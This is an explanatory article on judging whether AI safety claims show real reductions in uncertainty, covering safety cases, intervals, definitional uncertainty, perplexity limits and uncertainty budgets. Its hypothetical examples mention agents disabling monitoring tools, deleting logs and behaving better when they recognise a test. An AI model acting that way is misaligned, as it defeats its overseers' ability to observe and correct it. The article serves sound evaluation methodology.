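# Telling real reductions in uncertainty from false precision in AI alignment claims

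## What it means for uncertainty to shrink

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody can yet determine by inspection whether a given system does this, so much alignment work tries to reduce uncertainty about the risk. A developer may report that a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, down from 3% for its predecessor, or that the margin of error has halved. Such a statement may have become tighter because somebody observed something or because somebody changed a definition, an assumption or a formula, and the two cases can look identical in print. The tools for telling them apart come from statistics, safety engineering and metrology (the science of measurement).

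### Where the claims appear

Most claims of this sort appear in safety cases, evaluation results or research agendas. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that the British nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965 and that the automotive and healthcare sectors adopted it later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

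*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument splits this into two smaller claims, that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smallest claims. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Feakins and colleagues object that a template of this kind puts evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. The objection is fair, and it matters here because leaving out the argument makes it easy to leave an assumption unstated.

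The exact wording of the top claim matters too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case about a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp, with defeaters and "warrants" (the conditions on which each step depends). The case is meant to inform a decision about whether to fund more work, so its top claim is that somebody could later argue that the agent is safe to deploy, once the controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives. A reader who skims it could easily mistake this for the much stronger claim that the agent is safe to deploy now.

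*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the specialised evaluations that matter most for advanced models are expensive to build and often have only tens or hundreds of test items. Chance therefore plays a large part in any single score on them.

Research agendas make claims about which uncertainties remain and what work would reduce them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists what is unresolved at each stage of risk management. It warns that a short list doesn't mean a stage is in good shape, because researchers may understand the stage too poorly to say what its problems are. A list of open problems can also get shorter even when researchers have learned nothing new.

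### What form they take

The most explicit way to state uncertainty is a rate with an interval, such as a hypothetical 4 failures in 100 runs with a 95% range from 1.6% to 9.8%. Another is an upper bound, as in Barrett and colleagues' template that the probability of harm above some number of dollars or lives "is no more than Z%". A third is the probability that a claim is true, which is easily confused with the other two. Barrett and colleagues separate them with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecast is "sunny all day tomorrow", and the confidence in it is 95% because past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in twenty. A developer who tightens a claim from "no more than 2%" to "no risk" can therefore become less confident in it. Readers need to see both the claim and the confidence in it to tell whether the statement as a whole improved.

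Risk reports, in which developers publish assessments of the catastrophic risk from their own models, often use verbal ratings. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by August had raised its rating to "low", according to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A phrase like "very low" doesn't specify a range, so readers can miss a change in the uncertainty behind it. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further by requiring developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of potential harms, as AI Frontiers explains in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

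### Precision, accuracy and two kinds of error

Metrologists distinguish precision from accuracy, whereas in everyday English a "precise" figure is both finely stated and right. The field's international vocabulary, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement precision* as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions. It defines *measurement accuracy* as how close a measured value is to the true one.

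An analyst can compute precision from the spread of the results, for instance as a standard deviation. JCGM notes that no established method gives a number for accuracy, since that would require knowing the true value. The figure after a ± sign therefore usually describes precision, but readers tend to take it for accuracy.

The gap between the two comes from systematic error, which JCGM defines as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements. Random error is the component that varies unpredictably. In AI evaluations, random error is mostly sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of cases. It shrinks as more independent cases are added, and quadrupling their number halves it. Systematic error is common to all the observations, so collecting more of the same kind does not reduce it. Metrologists use "trueness" to mean how close the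 average of infinitely many repeated measurements would be to a reference value. JCGM's *measurement trueness* entry relates trueness only to systematic error.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real uses but only 1% of tests, because it often recognises that it is being tested and behaves better. Ten thousand test runs would then give an estimate of about 1%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. That range is narrow, but it excludes the real-use rate of 5%. A hundred thousand runs would narrow the range further without bringing the estimate closer to 5%.

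### Intervals and coverage

Analysts usually state sampling error as a 95% interval, which can be either a confidence interval or a credible interval. A confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the one reported range contains the true value, though people constantly read it that way. A credible interval does give that probability, but the analyst must first choose a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values before seeing the data, and then update it on the data by Bayes' rule. The resulting range contains the true value with 95% probability, provided that the prior and the rest of the model are right.

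The width of an interval alone is a poor guide to how much uncertainty has shrunk. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, imagine a senior researcher and a PhD student who randomly split the data from 50 participants into halves. The student's half gives 52 ± 2 and the senior researcher's gives 53 ± 4. The student wants to give the narrower result more weight. But the two results should count equally because each half has 25 participants from the same experiment, and the mean of the full data set is their plain average, 52.5. Morey and colleagues call the student's mistake the precision fallacy.

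A reviewer can judge both kinds of interval by their coverage, which is how often the ranges a method produces contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation, so that the true values were known. They drew 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 artificial test sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each method's range contained the true rate. The textbook formula, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, should have done so 95% of the time. Its coverage was 92.5% with 100 questions and lower on smaller sets. When a model gets every question right, the formula gives a range of zero width, which implies certainty. Two alternatives, the older Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian method, stayed close to the 95% target. The Bayesian method had an advantage because its prior matched the distribution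 from which the simulation drew the true rates. When Bowyer and colleagues removed that match, its coverage was generally still no worse than the textbook formula's.

### Real narrowing and false precision

A reduction in stated uncertainty is real if observations that could have come out differently caused it, and if the narrower range still contains the true value as often as stated. One test of the first condition is whether different observations would have moved the estimate the other way.

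False precision means stating a risk more precisely than the evidence supports, usually because the analyst left out a source of uncertainty or assumed it away. It often enters through modelling choices, such as a prior, an independence assumption or a definition. Every analysis needs these choices, and some are much better than others, but they affect the result without adding evidence.

A claim has to pass both questions. Ten test runs without a failure pass the first, because a failure would have raised the estimate. But if the claim's uncertainty is calculated with the textbook formula, it fails the second, because the formula gives a failure rate of 0% ± 0.

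### A worked example

The figures here are invented for illustration. A team wants to know how often an AI agent disables a monitoring tool during a task. Before any test, the team describes its uncertainty about this failure rate with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and variance

$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

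Width here means the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The team starts from Beta(1, 9). To update on test runs, it adds the number of failures to *a* and the number of clean runs to *b*.

| What happens | Distribution | Mean failure rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 9.0 points |
| Ten runs, no failures | Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4.8 points |
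| Ten runs, four failures | Beta(5, 15) | 25% | 9.4 points |
| No runs, different prior | Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 3.0 points |

The ten clean runs nearly halve the standard deviation, and this narrowing is real if the starting prior was reasonable and the test resembles actual use. The four failures leave the range slightly wider than before, but they are still good evidence, because the team now knows that its first guess was probably too low.

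The tightest result in the table comes from replacing the prior Beta(1, 9) with Beta(10, 90), without any new evidence. This has the same effect as adding 90 runs with nine failures, but nobody ran them. The change fails the first question because there were no observations that could have come out differently. It also fails the second. Beta(10, 90) puts 95% of its probability between about 5% and 17%, but if Beta(1, 9) accurately described what the team knew, the true rate lies in that range only about 44% of the time. If the team had records of 90 earlier runs with nine failures, by the same agent on the same kind of task, Beta(10, 90) would be the right distribution and the narrowing would be real. Reviewers should therefore ask which runs support a confident prior.

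Data can widen a range, which people often find odd. *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (2026) gives a condition for the Beta case, with a computer-checked proof: an outcome is sure to reduce the variance if the prior odds against it were no worse than 2 to 1. Here the odds against a failure are 9 to 1, and a failure on the first run would raise the standard deviation from 9.0 points to 11.1. If the team had instead used a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known spread in the data, every observation would have narrowed the range by the same amount, however surprising it was, and only the estimate would have moved. So whether a surprising result can widen the range depends partly on the choice of model. Even specialists get this wrong. The reply in *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), a post on a statistics blog, states that variance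 can only fall for yes-or-no data; a reader corrected this below the post with a counterexample of three successes followed by three failures.

Confusingly, statisticians also use "precision" for the weight a distribution has against new data. In the Beta model that weight is *a* + *b*, which always grows as data arrive, even when the variance rises. *Posterior variance* (2026) describes this contrast. For example, Beta(5, 15) has twice the weight of Beta(1, 9) but a larger variance.

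### What evidence does on average

Evidence does narrow a range on average. The law of total variance, which TU Berlin's *Conditional Variance and the Law of Total Variance* sets out, makes this exact. Write θ for the unknown failure rate and *Y* for the test result that has yet to arrive:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\theta \mid Y)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid Y])$$

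The uncertainty before the test equals the average uncertainty after it plus the variance of the estimate the test will produce. That variance cannot be negative, so the average remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the starting uncertainty. But this holds only on average, and particular results can increase the uncertainty. For the team with Beta(1, 9) and ten runs ahead of it, the variance will halve on average, but there is about a 5% chance of four or more failures, and in all those cases the range widens.

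The last term measures how far the estimate could move depending on what the test finds, which is why the first question matters so much. If no possible result would move the estimate, the term is zero, and the test cannot reduce the variance on average, however many runs it contains. If an analyst reports a narrower range after such a test, the narrowing came from something other than the test.

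Whether new data narrows a distribution also depends on the direction of the surprise. As a reader noted under *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, when a distribution has its longer tail on the high side, small surprises upward widen it and small surprises downward narrow it. Beliefs about the failure rate of a supposedly safe system usually have that shape, with most of the probability near zero and a long tail above. Clean results will therefore tend to narrow the range, and failures will tend to widen it. A safe system would produce steadily narrowing ranges, but so would a test that could not detect failures.

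A reviewer can ask the two questions of a published claim in a fixed order. The reviewer first identifies exactly what the analyst is estimating (which harm, by which system, in what use, over what period), because estimates of two different things cannot show that uncertainty has narrowed. Next, the reviewer lists the sources of uncertainty in an uncertainty budget, works out what a result with no failures can support, and asks whether the system could have failed the test. The reviewer then checks the steps from argument to confidence figure and reruns the model under other defensible choices. Finally, the reviewer compares the claim with independent measurements and later events before writing a verdict.

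## Checking that two estimates are of the same thing

The reviewer starts by writing out in full what the old and new claims each estimate. Each description should give the harm, the system, the use, the period and the unit (per message, per session, per year). A headline rarely has room for all five, so the reviewer may have to collect them from the methods section, the grading instructions and the footnotes.

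Suppose a developer reported last year that fewer than 1% of an agent's sessions contained an unauthorised action, and reports this year that fewer than 0.1% of the agent's tool calls (single uses of a program such as a file editor) are unauthorised. If a session has 40 tool calls on average, the new claim is weaker than the old one, even though its percentage is ten times smaller, because it allows unauthorised actions in up to 4% of sessions.

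### Definitional uncertainty

Sometimes the reviewer cannot finish writing out a claim because nobody settled what counts as the harm. Metrologists call the resulting uncertainty *definitional uncertainty*, which JCGM defines as the component of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity, however good the instrument. For example, a metre-long steel bar grows by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre with each degree of warming. If the definition of its length doesn't specify a temperature, and the workshop's temperature varies by five degrees, the length is uncertain by about 0.05 mm even with a perfect ruler.

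"The rate at which the model deceives users" has the same problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of conversations contain a statement that contradicts the model's written reasoning, and that the figure rises to 5% if confident guesses also count as deception. A million more conversations would make both estimates very precise, but the rate of "deception" would still be anywhere from 2% to 5%, depending on the definition. Words for severity cause similar trouble. For example, a Google DeepMind safety case does not define "severe harm".

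JCGM adds that any change in the descriptive detail of a definition leads to another definitional uncertainty. A developer who adopts the stricter reading of deception can therefore honestly report 2% with a narrow range. The sharper definition is useful, but the narrow range applies only to the new quantity, which excludes confident guesses, so someone who was worried about those guesses learns nothing about them from it.

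### Per interaction and per year

The unit can change the impression a figure gives even when everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Suppose that one interaction in 100 million causes a serious harm and that a service handles a billion interactions a year. The expected number of harmful events is then ten a year. If the events are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-8})^{10^9}\approx 1-e^{-10}\approx 99.995\%$$

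So "one in 100 million" and "almost certain" can both be correct descriptions of the same service.

The expected number of events is ten whether or not failures are independent, but the near-certainty of at least one event depends on independence. Suppose all the harm would come from a single hidden flaw, which has a 1% chance of existing and would cause 1,000 events in a year. The average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of no events. A reviewer who converts between units needs to know whether failures cluster.

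Ranges look narrower in small units too. For this service, a range of 0 to 2 in 100 million per interaction means 0 to 20 expected events a year. A per-interaction rate also doesn't show growth in use. If the rate halves while the number of interactions triples, the expected number of events rises by half.

Lawyers face this problem under the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show why it matters which event the probability describes. They use the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. This could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain by evening is close to certain. Similarly, the probability that an AI system causes harm in a given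 interaction is usually low, but the probability that it causes harm in at least one interaction during the year is much higher, because the chances accumulate across users and over time. Minor harms are easy to miss for the same reason. One social media post may barely affect a user's mental health, but thousands of posts might harm it.

The choice of event has legal consequences. Under Article 6(3), companies whose systems fall in the Act's listed critical areas can keep them out of the high-risk category if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk, so the company that benefits from a low figure can also choose the event. They call this "risk hacking". They argue from incentives and don't document any cases. Risk hacking doesn't require bad faith, since a per-interaction rate is often the easier figure to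 measure. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This takes little extra work, because anyone who knows the number of interactions can multiply it by the per-interaction rate to get the expected number of events.

Gasiola and colleagues also point out that an assessor can report the upper bound of a harm's probability to be cautious, or the lower bound to avoid needless regulation. A developer who gave an upper bound last year and a central estimate this year can report a lower figure without having learned anything new about the risk.

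### How a number tightens by redefinition

Other changes of definition can make a figure smaller or a range narrower, and most leave evidence in the documents. Several involve the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

| Change | Why the figure tightens | Trace in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower harm | Events that used to count no longer do | A new qualifier such as "severe" or "successful"; a revised glossary or grading guide |
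| Shorter period | The harm has less time to occur | A new end date, or "during testing" in place of "per year" |
| Excluded pathway | One route to harm drops out of the total | A longer out-of-scope list; a branch missing from the safety case |
| Changed threshold | Borderline cases move to the harmless side | A new cut-off, with similar raw scores but a lower failure rate |
| Changed model version or scaffold | The figure describes a different system | New model identifiers, tool lists, permissions or limits on running time |

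A changed threshold is the hardest to spot because it can narrow the range as well as lower the estimate. Suppose graders score 100 transcripts for harmfulness from 0 to 10, and 12 score 5 or more, including 3 that score 7 or more. With a cut-off of 5, the failure rate is 12% and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. With a cut-off of 7, the rate is 3% and the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. The interval is about 40% narrower, although the transcripts and scores are the same. Sampling error is smaller for rates close to zero, so almost any redefinition that removes failures also makes the result look more precise.

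Excluding a pathway can have an even larger effect. In a cyber safety case like the one from Barrett and colleagues, a developer might put the annual probability of serious harm at 0.8% to 1.2% for conventional attacks and 0% to 5% for novel ones (again, invented figures). If the next report covers only conventional attacks, almost all the uncertainty disappears from the estimate because the developer has dropped the pathway it understood least.

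Developers can have good reasons for all of these changes. A developer may shorten the period because it plans to replace the model in three months, and a new model may be safer than the old one. The reviewer needs to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the evidence. If the developer kept its transcripts, it can regrade last year's runs under this year's definition and publish both figures. If both the model and the scaffold changed, it can run each model in each scaffold. If the old model also fails less often in the new scaffold, the improvement is not all due to the new model. If neither comparison is possible, the reviewer should treat the two figures as estimates of different things and draw no conclusion about whether uncertainty has narrowed.

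Developers can also write definitions that are harder to manipulate. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) attempts this for a proposed limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. The definition is meant to keep the limit working even if companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape it, and to let reasonable experts agree on most classifications. In doubtful cases, it is meant to count too much rather than too little. A definition of harm built on the same principle would count borderline events by default, and developers would have to list any they wanted to exclude.

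### Exact measurements of a stand-in

An analyst may also measure something other than the quantity in the headline. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a future AI system could be, so researchers measure a stand-in that they expect to vary with it. They can measure the stand-in very exactly and still be uncertain about the danger.

Perplexity is a recent example. Large language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, they get rewards for doing tasks well. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gave probability $q_i$ to the token that actually came in position $i$ of a text with $N$ tokens, then

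$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i\right)$$

Lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity should be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be, but published OpenAI's scores. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose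 from about 37% to at least 45%.

With a stand-in like this, a developer can repeat the measurement on the same text and get the same answer, and can compare models built years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it involves a concrete number. They think the proposal is good but prefer other ways of slowing development.

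Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, about 0.876, and scores 137. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

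Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A very low loss is therefore a reason for caution, but a high loss gives little of the reassurance that a safety limit needs. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it first appears, since loss may measure pretraining well but the finished model poorly. Pachocki also names advances outside pretraining as a challenge and proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity.

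Perplexity scores from different developers are hard to compare, even though they share a name. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scores come from a data set of its own internal source code, and Kaplan notes that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The unit may also change within one company's curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900 and the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the new tokenizer cuts it into 900 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally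 well.

Better prediction also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better (lower) perplexity. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two possible answers each. One gives the correct answer a probability of 55% every time, so its preferred answer is always right, and its perplexity is 1.82. The other gives the correct answer 90% on nine questions and 10% on the last, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is 1.38.

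A limit also gives companies a reason to make their models' loss look worse. Kaplan argues that a company could do this at almost no cost without weakening the model, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly and so look less capable than it is. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

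Kaplan would add three measurements: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more closely related to the danger, but they need the same scrutiny. For instance, the evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. The forum post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that longer tasks also tend to need more specialist knowledge and problem-solving, so the result mixes several abilities.

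For any proxy, the reviewer should write down the quantity it replaces and look for cases where someone measured both. The stated uncertainty should include the scatter in those cases. For example, OpenAI's models alone span 22 points on the capability index at a loss of about 0.90, and measuring the loss more precisely would not narrow that range.

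## Listing every source of uncertainty in an evaluation result

Once a reviewer has settled exactly what a figure estimates, the next step is to list everything that might make it wrong. Metrologists do this with an uncertainty budget, a table of every known source of uncertainty with its size and its effect on the total. AI developers rarely publish anything like it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) notes that the benchmarks SWE-bench and Tau-bench report scores without intervals. OpenAI's system cards give intervals, but these cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems, and OpenAI warns that they can be too narrow.

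### How metrologists combine uncertainties

The standard method comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM, which dates from 1993. Its core is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The analyst first writes a measurement model, a formula that gives the target quantity $Y$ in terms of everything it depends on:

$$Y=f(X_1,X_2,\dots,X_N)$$

The inputs include instrument readings, corrections, and values from other people's work. An effect that isn't in the formula adds nothing to the stated uncertainty, so listing the inputs deserves the most attention. JCGM lists ten common sources of uncertainty, and several have obvious counterparts in AI testing. "Nonrepresentative sampling" would cover test scenarios that differ from real use, and inexact measurement standards would cover graders who make mistakes.

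The analyst then gives each input an estimate $x_i$ and a standard uncertainty $u(x_i)$, which is the estimate's uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. The analyst can calculate $u(x_i)$ from repeated observations (a Type A evaluation) or work it out from other knowledge, such as earlier measurements, a manufacturer's specification or general experience (a Type B evaluation). For example, if a handbook states only that an error is no larger than $a$ in either direction, the analyst can treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of $a/\sqrt{3}$.

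The distinction between Type A and Type B differs from the one between random and systematic error, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI judge, a language model that grades transcripts, wrongly flags some harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate causes a systematic error because it affects every test run in the same way. But if an evaluator measures that rate on transcripts labelled by people, the evaluation of its uncertainty is Type A.

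Next comes the sensitivity of the result to each input, $c_i=\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is how far the result moves when the input moves by one unit. The combined standard uncertainty $u_c(y)$ follows from

$$u_c^2(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i^2u^2(x_i)+2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N}c_ic_j\,u(x_i)u(x_j)\,r(x_i,x_j)$$

where $r(x_i,x_j)$ is the correlation between two inputs. The first part adds the contributions "in quadrature": the analyst squares them, adds them up and takes the square root at the end. Large entries therefore dominate. Contributions of 3 and 1 combine to 3.2, and halving the smaller one only brings the total down to 3.0.

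Correlations matter when inputs share a source of error. JCGM's example is ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. If the standard is wrong, all ten are wrong in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total resistance is 1 ohm. An analyst who left out the correlations would get 0.32 ohms. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with a safety score that averages ten categories of harm, all graded by one judge. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the method, warns against leaving out important sources or the dependencies between them.

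### A 2% misbehaviour rate, worked through

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs an agent 20 times on each of 100 scenarios. An AI judge flags 40 of the 2,000 runs (2%) as misbehaviour. The developer wants to know how often the agent misbehaves in real use.

The textbook standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{2000}}=0.31\text{ percentage points}$$

which gives a 95% range of about 1.4% to 2.6%. This would be right for 2,000 independent runs, but runs on the same scenario tend to resemble each other. If a scenario tempts the agent to delete a log once, it will probably do so again. The intra-scenario correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if runs on the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always end the same way. Survey statisticians multiply the variance by a "design effect", which for $m$ runs per scenario is

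$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+19\times0.3=6.7$$

if ρ is 0.3. The standard error grows by the square root of 6.7, to 0.81 points. The 2,000 runs are worth about 300 independent ones.

The judge makes mistakes too. Suppose that people labelled some transcripts by hand, and that the judge caught 20 of 25 genuine cases of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 3 of 600 harmless runs. Its catch rate $s$ is then 80%, with a standard uncertainty of 8 points, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is 0.5%, with an uncertainty of 0.3 points. If $q$ is the share of runs that the judge flags and $d$ is the difference between the rates in real use and in the test, the measurement model is

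$$Y=\frac{q-f}{s-f}+d$$

The developer has no data on $d$. Its best estimate is zero, but it thinks the two rates could differ by up to 1.7 points in either direction. Dividing 1.7 by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of about 1 point.

| Input | Estimate | Standard uncertainty (points) | Evaluation | Sensitivity | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, $q$ | 2% | 0.81 | Type A | 1.26 | 1.02 |
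| Catch rate, $s$ | 80% | 8 | Type A | −0.024 | 0.19 |
| False-alarm rate, $f$ | 0.5% | 0.3 | Type A | −1.23 | 0.37 |
| Transfer to real use, $d$ | 0 | 1 | Type B | 1 | 1.00 |
| **Result, $Y$** | **1.89%** | | | | **1.49** |

The sensitivities come from differentiating the model. For instance, the one for $q$ is $1/(s-f)=1/0.795$. Each contribution is the uncertainty times the size of the sensitivity, and the total is

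$$\sqrt{1.02^2+0.19^2+0.37^2+1.00^2}=1.49$$

The total includes no correlation terms because the two judge rates come from separate sets of transcripts. Even a perfect correlation between the rates would raise the total only to 1.53.

The estimate hardly changes, because the judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, but the uncertainty is almost five times the textbook figure. An uncertainty of 0.3 points in the false-alarm rate matters twice as much as one of 8 points in the catch rate, because harmless runs outnumber misbehaviour by about fifty to one, so a small change in the false-alarm rate produces many false flags. If the developer can label more transcripts, labelling harmless ones will help more than labelling ones with misbehaviour.

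Doubling the total for an approximate 95% range gives 1.9% plus or minus 3 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The GUM formula treats the model as a straight line near the estimate and usually assumes a bell curve, and both are poor approximations for rare events. JCGM's alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analyst draws a value for every input from its distribution, computes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If the distributions allow only possible rates, the range is lopsided and does not go below zero.

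Now suppose the developer runs ten times as many tests on the same 100 scenarios. The total error barely falls, from 1.49 points to 1.45, because the design effect rises to 60.7 and the clustered error only falls from 0.81 to 0.77. The textbook error falls from 0.31 to 0.10, which could be mistaken for a threefold gain in precision, but most of that gain is false precision. Running 2,000 tests on 2,000 different scenarios would reduce the total to 1.15 with a tenth of the runs. Adding more scenarios beyond that would help little, because the judge and the gap between tests and real use would keep the total above 1.08 even with unlimited scenarios.

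### Test items that come in groups

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended clustered standard errors for language model benchmarks with related questions, and showed how to calculate them from the scores without assuming a value for ρ. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Miller also showed that asking the same questions again removes only part of the variance. In one example, with questions ranging evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repeats remove only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

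*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real results. One test used school mathematics problems, many of which share a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

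The correlation between related items varies widely. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only 0.034, for a typical system, among programming tasks from the same code repository. An evaluator therefore can't assume a standard value, and the 0.3 in the worked example would need supporting evidence. The simple formula is also inexact. It underestimated the growth in spread for the mathematics problems by 13% to 21% because it doesn't account for the limited pool of templates the evaluator draws from.

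A test with very few groups may not contain enough data to correct its uncertainty interval for correlation within groups. Qiu tried the common remedy, resampling whole repositories from the test data. When all 40 programming tasks came from a single repository, every resample was the same, and the resulting intervals never contained the true score. Widening the usual interval using a correlation, ρ, estimated from ten other systems' published results brought coverage back to about 95%. This suggests estimating ρ for alignment tests from earlier models' results on the same scenarios, although a new model might misbehave in different ones.

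Small samples add a separate problem. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about the textbook formula for independent questions, described in the first section, also applies to Miller's correction. In their simulations of small tests with grouped questions, intervals from Miller's formula still contained the true value less often than stated. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the stated coverage, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from that same model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the software package evalstats, acknowledges the appeal of Bayesian methods for small studies but uses frequentist ones.

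The UK's AI Security Institute favours hierarchical Bayesian models, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for them. In such a model, each scenario has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution that the analyst estimates at the same time. The estimate for a scenario with only three runs also uses data from the other scenarios, so it isn't exactly zero even if all three runs are clean. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with resampling by group. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped the AI models were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

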